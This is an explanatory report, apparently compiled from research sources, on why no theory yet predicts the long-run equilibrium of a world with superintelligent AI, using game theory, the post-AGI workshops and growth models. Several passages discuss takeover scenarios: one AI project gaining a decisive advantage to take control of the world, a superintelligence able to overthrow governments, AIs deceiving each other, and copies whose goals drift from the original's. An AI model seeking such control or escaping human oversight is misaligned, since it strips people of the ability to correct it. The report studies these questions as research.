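# Why no theory yet predicts the long-run outcome of a world with superintelligent AI

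## The question and the claim that no model answers it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Most writing on superintelligence concerns how it might arrive and whether its makers could control it. Less of it concerns whether the world would settle into a lasting condition once superintelligent agents exist, and if so, which one. Several people who work on this question say they have no model that answers it.

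Researchers sort the possible outcomes by how many agents hold power. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. The agency might be an AI, or a government that commands one. In a multipolar world, several agents of comparable power persist. The number of powers does not determine how long an arrangement lasts. In the extreme case, called lock-in, values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. A singleton could produce lock-in because nobody outside it can overturn its choices, but it could also change its mind. Rivals in a multipolar world could produce lock-in too, by binding themselves to a treaty that none of them can leave.

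### What "end state" can mean

Economists and biologists use several ideas of an end state, and a small game shows how they differ. The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the hawk-dove game in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury subtracts 6. A dove makes a show of force but gives way to an attacker, and two doves share the prize. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each one's average payoff is half of 4 minus half of 6, which is −1. The table gives the payoff to the first animal named. Its last column shows the same game with a less severe injury, which is discussed later.

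| Encounter | Injury costs 6 | Injury costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk meets hawk | −1 | 0.5 |
| Hawk meets dove | 4 | 4 |
| Dove meets hawk | 0 | 0 |
| Dove meets dove | 2 | 2 |

The idea economists use most is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing alone. Suppose there are two players and the injury cost is 6. If one fights (the hawk) and the other yields (the dove), the hawk gets 4 and would drop to 2 by turning dove, while the dove gets 0 and would drop to −1 by turning hawk, so this is an equilibrium. The same outcome with the roles swapped is another, and there is a third in which each player fights with probability two thirds. The definition doesn't pick out one of these over the others or describe how the players would get there.

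A biologist is more likely to use "equilibrium" to mean the resting point of a process. Suppose animals in a large population meet at random, and the strategy that earns more points becomes more common. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 5*p* on average and a dove earns 2 − 2*p*. In the standard equation, the share of hawks changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(2 − 3*p*), which is the hawks' advantage over the doves, 2 − 3*p*, scaled by how common each type is. When half the population are hawks, they earn 1.5 against the doves' 1, so their share grows. At 80 per cent they earn 0 against 0.4, so it shrinks. The share stops changing at two thirds, where both types earn two thirds of a point. This equilibrium is called stable because the share returns to it after a small change in either direction.

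The rate is also zero when there are no hawks, because there is no hawk to copy. A population of only doves is therefore a resting point, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because any dove would gain by fighting. If a single hawk joins, it earns 4 while the doves earn 2, and the share of hawks rises towards two thirds.

The remaining idea is a population that mutants cannot invade, whose members follow what biologists call an evolutionarily stable strategy. Fighting in two thirds of encounters is such a strategy. A rare mutant that always fights does exactly as well as everyone else against ordinary members. But against its own kind it gets −1, while an ordinary member would get −2/3 on average against the same mutant, so the mutant slowly becomes rarer. A mutant that never fights also becomes rarer, because it gets 2 against its own kind while an ordinary member gets 3⅓ on average against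 it.

These distinctions matter for any forecast about AI. Someone who predicts that superintelligent agents will settle into peaceful trade might mean that no party would want to leave the arrangement, that it would stop changing, or that newcomers who behave differently could not spread. Each claim needs its own evidence. A world of cooperative AIs could stay unchanged for centuries, as the all-dove population does, and cooperation could still break down when somebody builds an aggressive AI.

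### What a working model has to contain

Now suppose an injury takes away 3 points instead of 6. Two hawks who fight can each expect 0.5 points, so a hawk averages 4 − 3.5*p*, while a dove still averages 2 − 2*p*. The hawk does better at every value of *p*, so everyone ends up a hawk. In general, the share of hawks equals the prize divided by the points an injury takes away, as long as the injury takes away more than the prize is worth. With a prize of 4, everyone becomes a hawk once an injury takes away 4 points or fewer. Although each injury now does half the damage, the average score falls from two thirds of a point to half a point because there is so much more fighting. A population made up only of doves would average 2 points.

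This model is a toy, but it does what a working model should. It gives a definite forecast and a threshold at which the forecast changes in kind, and an observer could tell which side of the threshold the population is on by measuring the harm an injury does.

It can do so because it has four inputs. The first is who the agents are, here a large number of equals who meet in pairs at random. The second is what they want, which the numbers in the table express. The third is what they can do, which is fight or yield. They cannot bargain, remember who attacked them last time or gang up on a hawk. The fourth is a rule for how the state changes, which is that animals with higher payoffs multiply. The calculation cannot start without all four, and if any of them is wrong, it still gives an answer, but for a different world from the one being studied.

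### One AI or many

In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, described how far we lack these inputs for AI. The published transcript, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), divides AI futures into "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". The first depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, until one system gets so far ahead of the others that it takes all the power. In the second, this runaway does not happen, and a large population of AIs, perhaps trillions, compete and cooperate in some sort of equilibrium. Millidge said that "we kind of know what's up" in the first case but that people have "no real clue" about the second. A separate essay by Millidge makes the same contrast and calls the consequences of the one-AI case "fairly well understood".

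Millidge thinks the outcome is understood when a single agent, or singleton, is in charge. The four inputs then shrink to one, what the agent wants, because there are no rivals whose moves need predicting. For economics, he concludes that wealth and ownership would exist only as long as the singleton allowed them, since it could rearrange everything. This simplifies the problem, but predicting the outcome still requires knowing what the singleton would want. Whether a singleton would arise and keep control is a separate question with its own literature.

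Millidge places many-AI futures on a scale from an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AIs hold each other in a semi-stable balance, to a "fully diluted" world with almost unlimited numbers of AIs. Direct game theory suits the oligopoly, and the large-population tools of economics and evolution suit the diluted world. The hawk-dove game shows that these methods can give different answers. With the same payoffs, two players can settle into one always fighting and the other always yielding, while a large population of interchangeable animals ends up two thirds hawk. So we need to know the number of agents before we can work out anything else.

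The number of agents may not be well defined for AIs. Millidge points out that two AIs might merge and pursue a joint goal where two people would have to trade, which would make being an "agent" a matter of degree. AIs might also exchange pieces of their trained networks, which he compares to bacteria passing genes to each other. In his account, agents also learn their preferences, and competition shapes which ones last, whereas economists usually take preferences as given. A model would then have to predict preferences as well as start from them.

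The set of possible actions is also unsettled. If AIs can inspect each other's internal workings, they may be unable to deceive each other. Millidge suggests that AIs with enough computing power may calculate case by case when cheating would benefit them, whereas people rely on rules such as not stealing. Either change could reverse a model's result. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. Players who meet only once should therefore cheat, but players who meet repeatedly and remember earlier games can do well by cooperating. An analyst who does not know what AIs will remember or be able to check cannot tell which result applies.

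How the state changes depends heavily on the rate at which AIs improve themselves, and Millidge has only circumstantial evidence about that rate. He thinks the evidence suggests diminishing returns, which would keep leaders from pulling far ahead and so favour a multipolar world. But he calls it "foolhardy" to make this kind of prediction with any confidence.

Millidge does have a positive idea about the many-AI case. He points to plankton, which exist in enormous variety although they compete fiercely and the ocean offers few separate niches. He credits frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it grows common because the others gain more from specialising in countering it. The hawk-dove game with an injury cost of 6 works this way, since hawks do worse as they become more common. The same is true when the cost is 3, but hawks never do badly enough for doves to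 survive. Predicting variety therefore requires knowing how strong the mechanism is, not just that it operates, and nobody has the numbers for AIs.

### The workshops and Duvenaud's verdict

Millidge was speaking at the second of three workshops on what follows AGI. The first took place on 14 July 2025, alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised it, according to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they said they would examine the roles humans could play after AGI and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any".

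There were thirteen talks, including one by Joe Carlsmith on whether cooperative agents can survive alongside agents bent on replicating and consuming resources. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe which argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce their own citizens' protections. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which some equilibria preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, for instance when only two states compete. Both men started from competition between states, but the conclusion depended on details such as the number of states.

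Duvenaud, who holds a chair at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, says in the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed a trajectory he finds especially plausible "in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He adds that there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there", and worries that the workshop may have given people the impression that experts are calmly handling things.

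This is a narrower claim than saying that no model exists. Duvenaud's sentence would still be true if somebody had an excellent model which predicted that humans lose out. A second remark of his comes closer to the broader claim. He wishes the organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders "just how undeveloped thinking in this area is". A model like the hawk-dove game is a tool for producing precise hypotheses, and by his account the speakers were not yet offering many. This is one organiser's judgement of one day, and ten of the thirteen recorded talks run for less than ten minutes, too short to lay out much of a model. He also wants to build a new research field, so he has some reason to stress how empty it is. But Millidge approached the many-AI case differently and came to a similar view.

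Duvenaud qualifies his verdict. He says the world will change massively, but "it's not a total mystery" what the main forces are likely to be, and he thinks historical parallels help people reason about them concretely. This seems right, but people can know the main forces and still have no forecast. For example, a biologist who knew only that prizes attract animals and injuries deter them would know the main forces in the hawk-dove game, but could not say whether to expect a population of two-thirds hawks or all hawks.

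The second workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, set aside alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, which many researchers regard as the hard part. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the organisers assumed that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align advanced AI, and then asked what comes next. They still had enough open questions to fill a day, including which ways of redistributing economic power would be politically stable and how people could stay involved in government when the machine alternative is more efficient.

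For the third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, the organisers asked almost exactly the question of this report. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asked what good stable states people might hope to reach, and whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values". The titles on the programme drew on quite different bodies of theory: Seb Krier on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale" (Coasian bargaining is settling conflicts by private deals over who may do what), Sean Lavelle on "AGI and Military Strategic Instability", and Michael Muthukrishna on "Cultural Evolution and Alignment". There was no sign that the speakers were refining a shared model.

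The title that most suggested a direct answer was Paul Christiano's, "A typical, reasonably-good future". Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI. Duvenaud's posts on the forum LessWrong up to early November 2026 don't summarize the third workshop, and a title alone is weak evidence of an argument, but Christiano's interviews give some idea of what he means by the phrase. In an earlier appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked him for a concrete picture of a good world after AGI. He called it a tough question and said that over really long spans of time it is hard to be concrete "without saying really silly things". He still guessed that economic life of some kind would continue in a "typical future", and explained that he often has in mind worlds that look achievable. "Reasonably good" in the 2026 title probably has the same modest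 meaning.

Christiano does not assume that the world will reach the outcome he described in Berkeley as typical and reasonably good. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates that on the current path, without any slowing down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system.

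## Why existing theories of equilibrium do not settle it

Economists have studied equilibrium since the nineteenth century and game theorists since the 1940s, but they have no result to apply to superintelligent agents. One reason is that the inputs to the theory are missing. Even with all of them, the theory might not predict the outcome, because it often allows a great many outcomes and sometimes allows none that lasts.

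### The list of players can change

Game theory starts from a fixed list of players. The welfare theorems of economics, which connect competitive markets with outcomes that waste no gains from trade, similarly take the traders and their preferences as given. This is a fair simplification for people, who cannot copy themselves or merge with one another. But an AI can run as many copies of itself as there are computers to hold them, two AIs might merge, and an AI with access to its own code might change its preferences.

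Copying upsets any arrangement that depends on the number of claimants. Suppose three AIs live on an income of 90, divided equally among all running copies, and each copy costs 5 to run. With one copy each, every AI receives 30 and keeps 25. An AI that starts a second copy collects two of the four shares, or 45, and keeps 35. The others then have the same reason to copy themselves. They stop when each AI runs four copies, because a fifth would bring in about 4.6 and cost 5. Each AI still receives 30 but now spends 20 on running costs, so it keeps 10 rather than the 25 an analyst would have predicted by assuming three players with one share each.

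A game theorist could fairly answer that this example can be solved by treating copying as one more move in a larger game and counting an AI and all its copies as one player, provided the copies want what the original wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for what AI agents do, supports this way of counting, since it identifies an agent by its continuing pursuit of goals and not by a physical body. On this view, an entity whose goals, beliefs and memories kept shifting would act too erratically to bring about anything in particular, so it would hardly be an agent. The paper adds that AI agents may be somewhat easier to identify than persons, because some philosophers think a person's beliefs and desires must be conscious, while an AI can respond to incentives whether or not it is conscious.

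So the theory can handle copying if goals stay the same. Whether they would is an open question, even for the AI that makes the copies. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, concerns agents that build successors or modify their own code. Such an agent has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do, and it could make a mistake. If the goals of the twelve copies in the example diverge, there might be anywhere from three to twelve players, depending on how many copies stay loyal, and the calculation gives a different result for each number.

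Merging is harder to model. Slime moulds live much of the time as separate cells, gather into one body to reproduce, and then disperse. Millidge has suggested that artificial minds might do something similar, in which case the number of players would change over time. A theorist could model each merger as a contract that fixes how much weight the merged mind gives to each party's goals. But the parties would have to agree on the weights, and theory rarely predicts a single agreement.

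### Too many equilibria

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how quickly possible agreements multiply. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players value a point in the next round at a fraction δ of a point now. Economists call δ the discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient player.

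Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on cheats forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much once δ reaches 0.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 points and cheating about 5.7, while at δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5.

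Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. AIs need not age and might remember each other's conduct for a very long time, and Millidge counts both among his reasons for thinking that they could cooperate better than people do. But two players who always cheat are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Patience also allows lopsided arrangements, as the table shows. In each case, a player who breaks the arrangement faces cheating forever after.

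| Arrangement | A's average | B's average | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cheat | 1 | 1 | any |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B always cooperates, A cheats every other round | 4 | 1.5 | about 0.84 |
| B always cooperates, A always cheats | 5 | 0 | impossible |

In the third arrangement, B tolerates A's cheating because if B rebelled, A would cheat in every round and B would average 1 instead of 1.5. Two very patient players could sustain an arrangement even worse for B, with A cheating in just under two thirds of the rounds. A would then average almost 4⅓ and B barely more than 1.

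The general result is the folk theorem, which covers games that the same players repeat indefinitely while observing each other's past moves. Each player has a punishment payoff, the lowest average to which the others can hold that player. If the players are patient enough, every achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than their punishment payoff can arise in some equilibrium, with a mild extra condition when there are more than two players. In the prisoner's dilemma the punishment payoff is 1, since a player who always cheats never gets less. Very patient agents therefore make prediction harder. Players with δ below 0.5 could not sustain steady cooperation, while players with δ near 1 could settle on almost any division that leaves both above 1. A similar result holds for programs that meet only once but can read each other's source code.

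Theorists call the task of choosing among these outcomes equilibrium selection. One idea is that intelligent agents would not stay in an arrangement that is worse for everybody than some alternative. Joe Carlsmith, who spoke at the first workshop on life after AGI, is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could coordinate to avoid that sort of waste. If he is right, we can rule out permanent cheating, but every arrangement in which one player can gain only at the other's expense remains possible. Across those arrangements, A's average still ranges from just over 1 to just under 4⅓, so the agents could still disagree about which one to choose.

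Another idea is that players settle on whatever stands out. In a symmetrical game that is surely the equal split, and two identical AIs might well choose it. AIs that differ in size would have several equal splits to choose from, such as one share per AI, per copy or per unit of hardware, and each party would favour the one that gave it the most. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) says that the problem of multiple equilibria "appears to have no principled, computationally feasible remedy". A particular case could still have an obvious answer, but somebody would have to know the case in some detail to find it.

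### Forecasting agents smarter than the forecaster

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Decades later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that minds greater than ours would build still greater ones on ever shorter timescales. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected the gap between superhuman minds and people to be as large. He described the arrival of such minds as a point "where our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

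The article *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to argue that we can't predict everything a smarter agent will do. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Similarly, anyone who could foresee everything a superintelligence would do would have to be superintelligent too.

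Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, accepts that the moves are unpredictable but argues that the result can still be predictable. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell how their moves would differ, so in any given position he would make the same guess about either player's next move. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. In both cases, he knows what someone wants and trusts their ability to get it.

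*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that we can know something about the outcome an agent will reach without knowing its moves. A forecaster assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. At every turn, the forecaster has the same expectations of both machines. But a sensible forecaster expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it, because the forecaster knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that this is unremarkable, because every thermostat behaves this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

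When several agents have conflicting goals, knowing those goals may not be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose a perfectly insulated room has a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 22°C and a cooler that runs whenever it is above 18°C. If the room starts between those temperatures, both machines run at full power. The room warms to 22°C if the heater is stronger and cools to 18°C if the cooler is stronger. If they are equally strong, the temperature stays where it started while both machines keep using electricity. An observer who knows both goals can predict only that the temperature will stay between 18°C and 22°C. To narrow that range, the observer has to compare the machines' strength.

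Yudkowsky's chess example depends on the same comparison. Kasparov's opponent also wanted to win, so the forecast came from the gap in skill. Elo ratings measure this gap, and a player who is 400 points ahead can expect about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half. Two players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5, whether they are beginners or machines far beyond any human. Agents in a multipolar world have comparable power by definition, so the relevant case is the one with equal ratings. Chess is also easier to forecast than many other interactions, because it has only three possible results and one player's gain is the other's loss. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a forecaster can know exactly what both players want and still be unable to rule out any of the divisions that the folk theorem allows.

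This does not weaken Yudkowsky's reply in the case he had in mind, where a single agent is much more capable than anything that opposes it. The reply also helps where rivals want the same thing, since none of them will try to prevent it.

### What history leaves out

Some people think the long record of rivals living side by side is a better guide than theory. Predators and prey coexist, firms compete for decades without destroying each other, and most states have neighbours they could fight but don't. Many strong AIs might reach a similar balance.

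The systems we can observe today are mostly the ones that lasted. Lake Victoria lost hundreds of species of cichlid fish after people introduced the Nile perch, and Guam lost most of its forest birds to the brown tree snake. Most start-up companies fail. If one in ten systems with many competing agents settled into a balance and the rest fell apart within a century, a visitor who arrived afterwards would find only balanced systems. The visitor would find the same if nine in ten had settled, and so could not infer from the survivors how likely a system is to settle. Even a balanced system may have destroyed some of its original members on the way to balance, and people worry that this could happen to humans among AIs.

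Researchers can correct for some survivorship bias by studying failures. Biologists have fossils, historians have written at length about fallen empires, and courts keep records of bankruptcies. Researchers can then ask what distinguished the survivors, but it is harder to know whether the lessons would apply to superintelligent AI. People cooperate partly because one person can do so little alone. An AI that could add computing power, copy itself and run many robots might need partners much less, and even an accurate count of human successes and failures would not show how such an AI would behave.

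The past success of free markets and elected governments is weak evidence that they will keep outperforming their rivals. Carlsmith has remarked that the record covers only about a hundred years and a small share of the political strategies that might exist. An arrangement that nobody has tried, and that most people would hate, could be more competitive.

Some arithmetic supports his caution. An order with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. A century of stability is therefore weak evidence that an order would last indefinitely rather than collapse within a millennium, and the question about superintelligence concerns at least that long.

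Those who trust the historical record more can point to a mechanism behind it. Millidge attributes the success of liberal societies in the 18th and 19th centuries to the way they let people with different beliefs set their differences aside and work together. If that is right, the mechanism need not depend on the participants being human, and AIs might arrive at something similar. This argument is stronger than simply citing a hundred years of success, because one can ask whether the conditions for the mechanism hold. These conditions include roughly equal power and gains from working together, and nobody knows whether either would last among superintelligent agents.

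### There may be no resting point

So far the difficulty has been identifying which state the world would settle into, but it might not settle into any. Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, and successful strategies spread as they did in the hawk-dove game. Let half the population play rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. Paper earns 0.25 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors spreads, and then rock does again. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with a third of the population playing each strategy, but this population circles around it forever without getting closer.

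Small changes in the payoffs alter this behaviour. If a win earns 2 and a loss costs 1, the cycles shrink and the population approaches equal thirds. If a win earns 1 and a loss costs 2, the cycles widen until nearly everyone plays the same strategy at any given time, and each strategy lasts longer than the one before it. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness forms a single ranking, giving the example of a shark that beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. If AI strategies beat each other in a loop, a forecaster would need to know the payoffs fairly precisely even to predict whether the world would stabilise.

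Making players cleverer does not guarantee that they will reach equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, no rule of a very broad kind leads players to equilibrium from every starting point. The result covers every rule that determines how strategies change next from the players' current strategies alone, without chance or memory of earlier play. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that brought every starting point to the loop would have to draw a solid region smoothly onto a ring. That is impossible because the ring has a hole and the region does not, so from some starting points the players end up somewhere else.

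Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 proof, have since pointed out that this theorem depends heavily on the choice of game. The variant relies on exact numerical coincidences among the payoffs, which almost no games have. For games without them, some rules do reach equilibrium. The simplest is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players must first find an equilibrium, and computer scientists have good reason to think that no fast method can do this for all large games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to work in all games has some flaw of this kind, but they have not proved it.

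Superintelligent players would be better at such calculations, though they would probably also face larger games that include other superintelligent players. But these results concern the worst case. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more encouraging result for large populations. It considers games that have an equilibrium in which every player sticks to a single action. When there are many players, each with only a few possible actions, a simple rule leads to such an equilibrium in nearly all of these games. This result would apply better to a world of very many AIs than to a world of two or three. It does not cover rock-paper-scissors, which has no such equilibrium, and the games that AIs actually play may not be typical.

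Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has a less mathematical reason to doubt that the world would settle into a stable state. He says political structures work for a while, then stop working and are replaced. He therefore distrusts a future in which each person has an AI that earns money and takes part in politics for them. It might go well at first, but people who only read their AI's reports would no longer be participants, and he thinks this would leave them in a precarious position when things changed. The only long-run answer he offers, which he says he dislikes, is for people to become partly AI through brain implants and so understand what their AIs understand. This might keep people involved in government, but it includes nothing to prevent governments from eventually failing.

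Still, a system that never settles down can be quite predictable. In the original game, with wins and losses of equal size, the product of the three strategies' shares never changes. If half the population starts by playing rock and a quarter plays each of the others, the shares will cycle forever, but none will ever fall below about 19 per cent or rise above 50, and over time each will average a third. A forecaster could therefore safely say that no strategy would die out, even without knowing which would lead in a given year.

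### Ruling outcomes out

Perhaps a theory of the long run should aim to rule outcomes out. Even if no model can predict the outcome, physical limits, selection and incentives might still exclude many candidates. Even Vinge reasoned this way, in the same essay in which he wrote of discarding our models. He predicted that no ban would prevent superhuman AI, because the advantages of automation are so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He may have been wrong, but he based the prediction on what competitors would want, without having to foresee what they would invent.

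Physics gives the firmest grounds for ruling out some outcomes. Alpha Centauri is more than four light years away, so a message from Earth and its reply take almost nine years. A government on Earth, however intelligent, could not direct the response to an emergency there as it happened, and would have to rely on local agents whose aims it had settled in advance. This rules out close central control over interstellar distances, but leaves open whether the local agents would stay loyal.

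Goals that many different agents share allow weaker predictions. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people who find a huge alien machine and recognise pipes and superconducting cables in it. They could tell that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Since energy is useful for almost any purpose, we can expect most kinds of superintelligent agent to gather it, and give less weight to futures in which they all ignore a large, easily accessible supply. Where agents copy themselves, selection also lets us rule out some outcomes, just as it rules out a lasting population of only doves wherever hawks can arise.

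In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one can calculate how much incentives exclude. On a plot of every pair of average scores the two players could produce, requiring that each gets at least 1 removes exactly a third of the area. This excludes the worst cases of exploitation, including the one in which B always cooperates and gets nothing, but it leaves both the equal split and the arrangement that gives B barely more than 1. The minimum of 1 also depends on B always being able to answer cheating with cheating. If A could disable B or take what it wanted by force, B's minimum would fall, and outcomes that incentives had excluded would become possible again.

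## A single agent that keeps control

A singleton would have no rivals whose behavior a forecaster must predict, but it has to form first. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation and the allocation of land. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could meet this standard. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

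Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He considered this "more likely true than not". He allowed for peaceful routes, such as a gradual convergence of values, and pointed to the long historical trend towards larger political units. The route most relevant to AI is a breakthrough that gives one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. The project could then stop everyone else from catching up. This route requires one agent to get far enough ahead of its rivals and then stay in control.

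### What a lead is worth

Being first gives an agent little power if a rival arrives soon afterwards. Millidge's condition for a large advantage is that the leader's capability doubles in much less time than its lead over its closest rival. If the rival follows the same path some months later, the leader is more capable by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. The table shows this factor.

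| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 128 |
| 3 months | 2 | 5 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A three-month lead amounts to three doublings if the doubling time is one month, so the leader might do the work of eight rivals. If the doubling time is twelve months, the same lead is a quarter of a doubling, which a rival might make up by running a few more computers.

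A seven-month gap between countries is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Individual models now usually hold the lead more briefly. GPT-4 topped Epoch's Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language model performance, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Capabilities also spread beyond the large companies. When Epoch AI reviewed its findings for 2025, the best models that anyone can download and run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

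This record is evidence against the idea that a small lead naturally grows into a large one, but only under the conditions of the past few years. It covers only models that companies chose to release, and a company could keep a better one to itself. It also tracks models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own leading model stays ahead for longer than the seven-week figure. Most importantly, people did most of the research behind these models, and the pattern might not hold once AI does that research.

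### When a lead grows

The table assumes a steady doubling time. Under recursive self-improvement the doubling time could change, because a more capable AI would be better at AI research. A simple model of this is d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ, where *I* is capability, *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* determines how much faster a more capable system improves. Dividing by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, *cI*ᵏ⁻¹. If *k* is 1, every system grows at the same percentage rate, and the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If *k* is below 1, percentage growth slows as capability rises, so the follower grows faster than the leader and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If *k* is above 1, percentage growth speeds up as capability rises, so the leader grows faster and the ratio increases.

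Suppose the leader starts at 1.2, the follower starts at 1, and *c* is 0.7 a year. At *k* = 1, both double about once a year, and the leader is about three months ahead. The table gives the ratio of leader to follower for different values of *k*.

| *k* | At the start | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.25 | no answer |

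The last entry is missing because, at *k* = 2, the leader's capability becomes infinite after about fourteen months. The follower's capability is only 6 by then, and it becomes infinite about three months later. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before that point. The singleton hypothesis depends on whether the leader can take control while the equation still roughly holds.

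The ratio may not be the right measure of power. At *k* = 0.5 the ratio falls, but the difference between the two systems grows from 0.2 to about 0.9 over ten years, which would help the leader if control required a fixed margin. The value of *k* also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose an AI index rises by the same number of points every year. The index itself grows with *k* = 0, but if each point stands for the same percentage gain in useful ability, that ability grows with *k* = 1. Anyone who claims that *k* is above 1 therefore has to say which quantity is growing.

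### Whether AI research sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether *k* in the growth equation is above 1 for AI research. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms lead to better models, which help researchers find still more efficient algorithms. This feedback puts *k* above 1 if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1 per cent, with no extra researchers or computers.

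In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, tripling efficiency raises models' scores on Epoch's index by about seven points. If each point makes AI research 15 per cent more productive, seven points make it about 2.7 times as productive. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. The extra research would then nearly triple efficiency again. At about 15 per cent a point, progress could therefore keep itself going without more people or chips. At 9 per cent a point, the first tripling would lead to a 1.8-fold gain, then a 1.4-fold gain, and the effect would die away.

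They estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering work at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

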